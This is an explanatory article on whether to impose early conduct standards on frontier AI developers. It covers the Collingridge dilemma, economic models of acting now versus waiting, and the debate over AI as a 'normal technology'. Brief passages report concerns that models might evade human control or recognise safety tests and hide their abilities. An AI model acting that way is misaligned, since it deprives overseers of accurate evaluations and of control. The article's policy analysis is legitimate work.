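# Early conduct standards for AI developers: the arguments for and against

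## What an early conduct standard is, and what is in dispute

A conduct standard for AI developers is a rule or pledge about how a company must behave while it builds and releases AI models. It covers which tests the company runs, what it publishes, how it guards its models against theft, which incidents it reports and, in some proposals, how long it waits before building a stronger model. Since 2023 several governments have passed such rules, and many companies have written their own, but most of these practices are still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document on how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Only a small number of jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties.

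Much of the argument is about timing. A standard is early if it applies before serious harm has occurred at scale, or before anyone knows the form of the harm well enough to write precise rules against it. Policymakers who act too soon may impose ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

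### How it differs from other rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding security holes in software. A conduct standard might oblige the company to let outside testers measure that ability before release. A rule on uses would leave the training alone and govern what people do with the finished product. Much of the European Union's AI Act works like this. As Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues explain in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), the Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, healthcare and education. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has duties because of the hiring, whoever trained the model underneath. (The Act also puts some duties on developers of general-purpose models, so one law can hold both kinds of rule.)

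A product ban takes a whole type of product off the market. The AI Act also includes such a ban. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the Act's four tiers of risk, from "unacceptable" down to low, and the top tier includes systems that score citizens on their social behaviour. A general pause goes further because every developer has to stop, including the careful ones. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

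The line between conduct standards and bans or pauses is a little blurry. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, which amounts to a ban on that model. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also asked for speed limits on using AI to build better AI, which look rather like short pauses. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Both proposals still belong with conduct standards because a developer can meet them by doing something, such as fixing the model or waiting out the interval, and then carry on.

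A standard also does not have to be a law. On 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

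### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies do this, partly because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is less clear how near the highest level a model must be. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, so what counts as frontier changes as the technology advances. This is a sensible description but would be awkward to use as a legal test, and Amodei would use a compute threshold instead.

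The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the developer's work into six stages, which overlap in practice. The right-hand column below adds an example of a duty that a standard could set for each stage.

| Stage | What the developer does | A duty that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects and filters text, images and other examples | Filter out dangerous knowledge, such as weapons recipes |
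| Pre-training | Trains a base model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Protect the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from theft |
| Post-training | Refines the model, alternating training with tests | Let a qualified outsider test for dangerous abilities |
| Integration | Adds tools, an interface and filters | Keep filters that block harmful requests |
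| Release | Opens the model to staff, customers or the public | Publish test results; hold back a model that fails |
| Monitoring | Tracks use and ships updates | Report serious incidents promptly |

Release is the obvious point to apply a rule because it is a visible event with a date, but a rule tied to release has two weaknesses. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards more easily, so any duty that starts after release starts too late. A company can also run a powerful model for its own staff without releasing it, and outsiders know especially little about such internal use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Amodei's November principles are meant to cover internal use. Besides speed limits, they include embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access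 like an employee's.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can still steer a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain, with some reason, that many writers cite it without engaging with the rest of the book.

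Collingridge used the car to illustrate the two problems here, one of information and one of entrenchment. Croy (1996) sets out the example in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but change is hard because altering the car means altering the many technologies that depend on it. Entrenchment is also political. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes groups that gather around a technology, acquire an interest in its continuance and obstruct control.

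Collingridge thought people could keep control of technology by making decisions they can correct, rather than by forecasting better. By the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove at little expense. In practice this means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and being wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs or specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least the last two of these features. Collingridge also named competition between firms or states as an obstacle, because fewer people explore alternatives or listen to critics once everyone is racing along one path.

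Croy has a good objection to this. Correctability costs money, and someone has to decide how much of it to buy. The right amount depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, let alone shown that it was worth the price. Croy answers that early ignorance is not total, since prediction comes in degrees. A developer or a government can at least make sure that some of the options under development are correctable.

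History also suggests that the dilemma is a tendency, not a law. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial countries have managed many risks well, including some that were poorly understood. Its main examples of these are civil aviation and nuclear power, where a modest number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, engineers could build in several layers of protection, and nearly everyone accepted the need for control. The article finds more trouble with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AI seems to share features of both groups, since a few companies train the strongest models while the uses are widespread, and this is part of the appeal of placing duties on developers.

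People on both sides cite the dilemma. Eguiluz and colleagues use it to argue for rules before AI becomes too embedded to change. Amodei uses it to explain why detailed legislation looked risky in 2023 and 2024, when the dangers were still unclear. Both readings are valid because a standard is also a decision made under ignorance. Officials can get it wrong, and it can become entrenched, just as a technology can.

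### The pacing problem

A related difficulty is the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to move more slowly than the technology it governs. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats it as compounding Collingridge's dilemma. The two problems are distinct, since a legislature could understand a risk perfectly and still take years to pass a bill. Amodei illustrates the gap by saying that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code and now they write most of the code the big AI companies use, while Congress can take several years to act on anything.

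Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, discussed why regulation lags behind technology in a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. He attributes the lag partly to people adopting new tools quickly and coming to expect better ones, and partly to government becoming less able to adapt. He regards the Collingridge dilemma as much the same problem, except that it implies a remedy, which is to control a technology while it is young.

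The pacing problem does not imply that governments should legislate sooner. If a bill takes three years, that is a reason to start before the harm arrives, but equally a reason to leave out technical detail, which will be out of date by the day the bill takes effect. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates can freeze early assumptions into law.

### Three questions and four camps

The dispute comes down to three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

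Whether acting early is justified depends on how likely and severe the harms are, how much people would learn by waiting, and whether they could still repair the damage afterwards.

One dispute is whether early action backfires through overreach, meaning a standard that covers more developers, demands more, or fixes more detail than the risk justifies. Amodei reports from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy that, under a rigid list of requirements, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. Carvão and colleagues add that bad rules can entrench large incumbents or push firms towards laxer jurisdictions. Another dispute concerns who is calling for a standard. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,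 agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

One dispute is whether a country that restricts developers in rival countries should also advance the AI capabilities of democracies. Amodei wants to do both, through a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, builds up its own AI and denies those supplies to adversaries. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year, according to Parekh. The World Internet Conference emphasises safety tests, verification and incident reports that work across borders. These aims can overlap to some extent, since Amodei favours safety talks with China as well as export controls.

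The people who answer these questions fall roughly into four camps.

- Act early and bindingly. Eguiluz and colleagues defend the AI Act on these grounds, and Amodei has asked for binding US rules since June 2026.
- Begin with disclosure and tighten later. Developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and legislators use what they learn to write narrower rules. This was Anthropic's position in 2025.
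- Wait, and rely on existing law and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", and people who favour a hands-off approach often point to the lightly regulated internet of the 1990s.
- Stop development instead. On this view no set of conduct rules makes it acceptable to keep building stronger systems now. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

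Positions in this dispute can change. Anthropic went from supporting disclosure to supporting binding rules in about a year. Amodei attributed the change to new evidence, chiefly the ability of a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

The main dates are these:

- **2023:** In October President Biden issues an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.
- **2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act. California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks.
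- **2025:** President Trump revokes Biden's order. California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) pass transparency laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order backed by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. In September ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies are still asking the White House to publish it.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk respond favourably. Six firms sign the White House accord.
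- **November–December 2026:** Amodei outlines binding legislation, to a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

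## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A government considering an early standard has to decide before it knows whether the technology is dangerous. It can estimate the harm each option would do if the technology turns out to be dangerous and if it doesn't, weight each harm by how likely that case is, and compare the totals. Nobody has good numbers for frontier AI, so the totals alone won't settle much. But the calculation can still show people which of their disagreements affect the answer, and some of those disagreements have little to do with AI.

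### A two-period illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose there are two periods of a few years each. A conduct standard costs C = 1 for each period it is in force and completely prevents the harm during that period. The technology is dangerous with probability p = 0.1, and everyone learns whether it is at the end of the first period.

If the government acts now, society pays 1 in the first period whatever the truth is. If the technology proves dangerous, the rule stays and society pays 1 again. If the technology proves harmless, legislators repeal the needless rule with probability r, and otherwise society goes on paying for it. The expected cost of acting now is

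C + pC + (1 − p)(1 − r)C = 2 − 0.9r

If the government waits, society pays nothing unless the technology is dangerous. In that case it suffers a harm h in the first period and then needs a rule anyway. The late rule costs k = 3 times as much as an early one, because companies have to rebuild products and habits that they have already settled into. The expected cost of waiting is

ph + pkC = 0.1h + 0.3

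Acting now and waiting cost the same when h = 17 − 9r, where h is the harm as a multiple of the standard's cost per period and r is the probability that legislators repeal a needless rule. If they never repeal it, acting now costs less only when the harm is more than 17 times the standard's cost per period. That threshold falls to 12.5 times if they repeal it half the time, and to 8 times if they always do.

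Two advisers who agree that the chance of danger (p) is 10% and that the harm (h) would be 12 should still give opposite advice if one expects Congress to correct its mistakes and the other expects it never to do so. Because they disagree about legislatures, more evidence about AI would not resolve their dispute unless it changed p or h by a lot.

The estimate of p matters even more, as the break-even harms for some other values show:

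| Chance that the technology is dangerous | Never repealed | Repealed half the time | Always repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 27.5 | 18 |
| 10% | 17 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Published estimates for AI differ by more than this. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) compares the 75% chance of catastrophe that AI Futures Project forecasters give for a rapid and unregulated advance with medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures describe different events, so they should not be used in the calculation without adjustment. Still, at 75%, acting now would cost less even if the first period passed without harm, since society would probably need the rule later, when it would cost three times as much.

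The illustration assumes that the standard would prevent all of the harm, which favors early action. If it prevented only half, every break-even figure would double.

It is also generous about repeal. The sum assumes that legislators keep a rule that people need and drop only a needless one, but real repeals are not so discriminating. Suppose that they repeal half of all rules regardless of need, and that a dangerous technology with no rule does the same harm again in the second period. The break-even harm then rises to 24, which is worse than the 17 for a rule that nobody can repeal. So what helps the case for acting early is repeal that responds to evidence, and a rule that is merely fragile is a poor substitute. (A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, can fail in the same way.)

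American experience offers examples of both problems. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, a newsletter article sceptical of regulation, argues that flawed laws can last for decades with little effort to improve them, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, the environmental review law that took effect in 1970. Biden's executive order on AI was easy to remove, but Trump revoked it after an election, without anyone having learned that the technology was harmless.

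### Irreversibility and option value

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value". Both opponents and supporters of early regulation can appeal to it. A government that waits can still decide not to impose the costs of regulation, and a government that prevents the harm can still allow the technology later. Which side the argument favors depends on whether the harm or the costs of regulation would be harder to reverse.

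Environmental economists have studied this choice for decades. Saphores and Carr examined a pollutant that builds up over time, where the damage lasts and money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered. The lasting damage favors acting early, while the unrecoverable spending favors waiting, so no simple rule follows when uncertainty is small. When uncertainty is large enough, they find that emissions should fall immediately, contrary to the common intuition that great uncertainty is a reason to wait. This result concerns one kind of pollution problem and would not automatically apply to AI standards.

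*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) models a climate planner who can cut emissions now or first wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The benefit of waiting is proportional to how much the new estimate reduces the uncertainty, measured as variance. Waiting also carries a penalty for damage that becomes irreversible in the meantime, and if that penalty is large enough, acting now is better. Waiting can therefore be the best policy when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast approach to a tipping point favour early action.

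Frontier AI is hard to place on this scale because both speeds are high. People learn a great deal about AI models every year, but by then developers have moved on to stronger ones, and some of what people learned may no longer apply. How people learn also matters, and the economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about this more than about anything else.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for going slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched then cannot switch back. They assume that the damage in each sector is proportional to how good the technology has become by then, because a more capable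 system does more harm when misused.

People in this economy learn just by letting time pass. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, so every quiet year is mild evidence that none is coming. By Bayes' rule, the estimated probability of disaster, μ, falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch once the immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ) times the chance that the sector cannot switch back times the discounted value of everything it would lose if stuck. As μ falls, switching becomes worthwhile for more sectors, starting with those that have the least to lose. The best path is therefore gradual, typically slow at first and faster later.

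In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, and an expected wait of 20 years if it is. Damages run from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be stuck with it. On these numbers, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

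Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do is large. This is because the damage grows along with the technology, and because when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little by comparison. In sectors where the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay.

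Companies left to themselves would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct both mistakes. If officials cannot set such taxes, they can still do better than nothing by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

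Acemoglu and Lensman's model concerns the users of a technology, whereas a conduct standard concerns its developers. The difference matters because the new technology in the model improves at a fixed rate even if nobody uses it, so an economy that holds back can adopt a better version later. Real AI companies fund their research partly from sales, so slower adoption would probably slow improvement, and the model probably understates the drawbacks of delay. For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that using the technology neither raises the chance of disaster nor teaches anyone about the risk.

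### Learning by using

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops the last of these assumptions and reaches quite different advice. Gans contrasts "lab learning", which doesn't require the technology to be in use, with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology in practice.

Gans's model also has two periods. A planner chooses a level of adoption. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance of finding out.

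Suppose, for example, that b = 1, d = 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If the chance is 27%, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. The technology has a 73% chance of being harmless, in which case the planner keeps the benefit in the second period. This adds an expected gain of about 0.66. If people can stop using the technology after bad news, full adoption is easily the better choice, even though the chance of harm is slightly above 25%.

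If people cannot stop, the same planner should begin with about 45% adoption and go further only if no warning arrives. An optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 20%, would have adopted fully at once without the prospect of learning. With that prospect and no way back, about 69% is best. Gans's general results, for how learning changes adoption in the first period, are these:

| How people learn | If they can stop using the technology | If they cannot stop |
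|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies when people can learn about a technology in the lab but its adoption can't be reversed. Gans thinks lab learning works well when the test resembles real use, as it does for drugs and many physical products, and badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Researchers in a lab might find that a chatbot makes school assessment harder, but they could hardly tell whether pupils would lose motivation or gain a good tutor over several years.

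Gans was answering calls for a pause, and the argument is much weaker against most conduct standards. A pause stops people from using the new models and so from discovering that the pause was needless. In the two-period illustration, legislators would never learn that they should repeal the rule, and the break-even harm would stay at 17 however willing they were to repeal it. A duty to test models and report incidents leaves the product on the market and adds to what officials know, so they can act early and still learn early.

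Learning by use also works only if the first harm is small enough to bear. In Gans's model, the planner gets a warning after at most one period of damage and can then stop if the technology is reversible. This is a fair description of a flawed hiring tool. But if the first clear sign of danger were a catastrophe, the information would arrive too late to help. The case for rapid adoption therefore rests partly on small harms coming before large ones, and nobody knows whether they would for some of the dangers that worry supporters of early standards.

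Gans leaves out competing companies and the concentration of power, and assumes a single planner, though the world has many governments. He points out that countries can learn from one another's experience, which gives each a reason to let another go first.

### Learning by building

Some knowledge about frontier AI comes from building the next model, rather than from waiting or using existing ones. Before Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, for example, nobody could have measured how well it exploits software vulnerabilities. The developer usually learns such things first and does not have to share all of them.

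In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that keeps advancing a technology nobody can un-invent, and learns privately about its harms and benefits along the way. At any given estimate of the danger, the developer wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because others would bear some of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across every way the developer might learn.

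Koh and Sanguanmoo propose charging the developer a fixed fee to take part, leaving its research otherwise untaxed up to a hard limit, and requiring it to stop there. A developer that decides to stop before the limit must have become pessimistic. The regulator, which is less keen to continue, would then want to stop too, so it is best not to distort the developer's decision. The limit guards against what they call weak optimism, where each month without a disaster leaves the developer just confident enough to carry on, although the regulator would stop if it held the same belief. With a steady tax on research and no limit, the regulator's worst-case losses can be arbitrarily large.

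If the regulator learns too, the best policy is to adjust the limit as the regulator's own estimate of safety changes, and for no other reason. A regulator with no expertise has no sound basis for tightening or loosening the limit, so under this policy officials who understand the technology are valuable to developers as well as to the public.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both learning by building and learning by waiting. Some side effects of a technology appear only when developers push it further, some only after time has passed, and some only when both happen. In this setting, an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. The regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap to new information, and a developer that stays below the cap pays nothing.

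In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled development directly and knew only what it knows now. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under this cap, the public does at least as well as it would under direct control, whatever else the developer learns and however much it discounts harm to others. The difficult case in the proof is a developer that goes slower than the cap. It may do so in order to stay at a low level if bad news comes later, and because the technology is irreversible, this restraint benefits the public at least as much as it benefits the developer.

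The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would clearly serve it better. Promises and threats are often not time-consistent. For example, a regulator might announce a severe tax to frighten developers and then see no reason to collect it, and developers who foresee this will ignore the announcement. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee, provided that the technology has a finite number of levels.

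The worst case covers what the developer might learn and want, but not how dangerous the technology is, so the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger, and the argument about p remains. The theorems also address what form a rule should take, not when to adopt it. An optimistic regulator would set the cap so high that no developer ever reached it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the 2023 pause letter was premature, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. They suggest that society may still be some distance from needing any policy.

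Their judgment of the letter may be right, but the good outcome is weak evidence for it. In the two-period illustration, waiting turns out well nine times in ten, even when the possible harm is large enough to make acting the better choice.

### Rivals, regulators and wasted time

None of these four models includes a rival that carries on while others hold back. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post about an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, welcomes the model and lists factors that would strengthen the case for speed, including rival nations with worse values and less reliable safety procedures. Another is a regulator that makes the technology riskier, for instance by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The four models have a real gap here, because they allow for regulators who lack knowledge but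 not for incompetent ones or for rules that backfire.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin them both. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends by a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, the race can end with neither ever stopping, which makes disaster certain. A government in this position gains little from making one company wait, and more from a standard that covers both and lets each check on the other. However, faster detection can also tempt a company to keep going until its rival stops.

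*Technology Speed Limits* also leaves out lobbying. Its cap moves only when the regulator learns something, but companies under a real cap could make a great deal of money if it were loosened, and they would lobby for that. Large companies that have already paid to comply with a needless rule may also lobby to keep it because it burdens newcomers. In the terms of the illustration, lobbying makes repeal less responsive to evidence, whether the evidence favors keeping the rule or repealing it.

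In the models of learning, time is only a source of information, but many people who want to slow AI down hope to use the time to make it safer. Li Gan (a different economist from Joshua Gans) examines whether this would work. In this model, running the current AI system adds risk every month, and each step to a stronger system adds further risk, however long the step takes. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it raises the total risk if safety research achieves nothing.

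Li Gan estimates the effects of acting at different times, using the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. Stretching an 18-month advance to 30 months by restricting research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Near the end of the 18 months, a pause does more harm than good because a dangerous system is already running and few steps remain to be made safer. These estimates support acting early only if safety research works fairly well. A later delay can be better if stronger models make the research much more productive and earlier findings go out of date.

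Waiting to write a rule does not have to mean leaving developers alone. Another paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finds that in many scenarios, making companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restricting them in advance. One advantage of liability is that nobody needs to know beforehand what form the harm will take. It works less well when the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for, and large potential harm is what makes early action worthwhile.

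### Facts that would help to decide

These models differ partly on factual questions that people could investigate. It would help to ask how people discovered the harms and dangerous abilities that are already known. If tests before release caught most of them, lab learning is a fair description, and developers would lose little knowledge by delaying a release for testing. If most came to light only through use, Gans's argument is stronger. The answer probably differs by type of harm. Tests before release can measure whether a model finds security holes, for example, but not how its use by millions of people will affect a labour market.

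Whether people can undo a release is easier to establish, and the answer also varies. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. The same developer can therefore have a product in each column of Gans's table, and it would be reasonable to ask for more caution with the one that nobody can withdraw. Even when a company can withdraw a model, it may find it hard to do so once hospitals or banks depend on it, which is the entrenchment half of the Collingridge dilemma.

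Researchers could also study the cost of a late rule. In the illustration, a late rule costs three times as much as an early one, but no evidence supports that figure. If it cost ten times as much, the break-even harm would fall from 17 to 10 with no repeal, and from 8 to 1 with certain repeal. Records of what companies in other industries spent to comply with safety rules introduced before or after they built their plants would at least suggest a range.

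The chance of repeal may be the easiest to estimate, because it depends on how legislatures behave and not on what future models can do. Researchers could collect past safety rules that proved unnecessary and count how many are still in force. They would also have to count the necessary rules that legislators repealed, because a high repeal rate supports acting early only if most of the repealed rules were unnecessary.

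## Judging whether the evidence of risk is strong enough

The two-period illustration used one number for the chance that the technology is dangerous. Officials who have to defend a rule in public need to explain what evidence supports that number, and people disagree about what evidence would be enough. Some want documented harm, such as a serious cyberattack that a model made possible. Others would accept a test showing that a model can do something dangerous. The researchers who called for rules in 2023 had little evidence of either kind and relied on a forecast about models that did not exist yet.

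### The 2023 case for acting ahead of harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) conceded that the models then in use did not appear to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were concerned that the next generation might evade human control, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They gave three reasons not to wait for proof.

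Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and they find out what else it has learned only afterwards, if they think to test for it. A rule that covers only models known to be dangerous would therefore apply too late, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that could be dangerous. Released models are also hard to control because users find ways around the safeguards. Models also spread through theft or publication, beyond the reach of their original safeguards.

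The standards they proposed were fairly mild: risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the results, and further checks after release. They also discussed requiring licences to release frontier models and possibly to develop them, which is a much heavier demand to base on a forecast.

Anderljung and colleagues' argument requires only that harm can't be ruled out, not evidence of harm. This makes it hard to refute but also hard to limit, because almost any new model could have an ability that nobody expected. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

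The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* goes further, calling for safety guarantees before developers build certain systems. It argues that a model that fails its safety test already exists inside the company, where someone could steal it or release it by accident, and that a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. The worry about theft is reasonable, but it is hard to see what could support such a guarantee when there is no model to test.

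### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories to suit it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

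Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own checks. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such experiences to keep institutions cautious, which would give regulators time to see problems and respond.

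Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 sequel, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that slow adoption offers little reassurance about criminals. An attacker can use AI without the reorganisation a factory would need. On misuse, their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can withstand the attacks that succeed.

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is resilience, built from defences spread across society. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI. Against cyberattacks, they can pay people to report flaws and help hospitals, schools and power grids test their systems. Restricting what developers release relies instead on a single point of control. That was at least workable for nuclear weapons, which need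 enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones. If a model leaks or training becomes much cheaper, a country that relied on restricting releases has little else to protect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures would do damage if the premise behind them is wrong. They worry less about a machine takeover than about the concentration of power that would follow if licensing and bans on open models left fewer companies in control of AI. Many products would then depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study safety. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models, which would make society more resilient if AI is a normal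 technology, could release something uncontrollable if it is not.

The sequel offers a rough scale for how much justification an intervention needs. It needs more if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. On this scale, a duty to report incidents would need little justification. A legal power to block a release would need much more, because it acts before harm occurs and burdens the toolmaker rather than the person who misuses the tool, although a legislature would have voted for it. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary pre-release testing near the bottom of the scale and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare.

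They also support transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help whichever view of AI is right. They therefore disagree with Anderljung and colleagues mostly about licences and restrictions on release, and much less about testing and disclosure.

### What their critics reply

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since a doctor can use a chatbot every day but only for a few minutes. The group has a better argument about the early adopters it cares most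 about, which are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies use their models to build stronger ones, a dangerous model could exist long before the rest of the economy has adapted to earlier ones.

The two sides also disagree about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the kind of calculation used in the two-period illustration. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count or a precise model of how one would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show that it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

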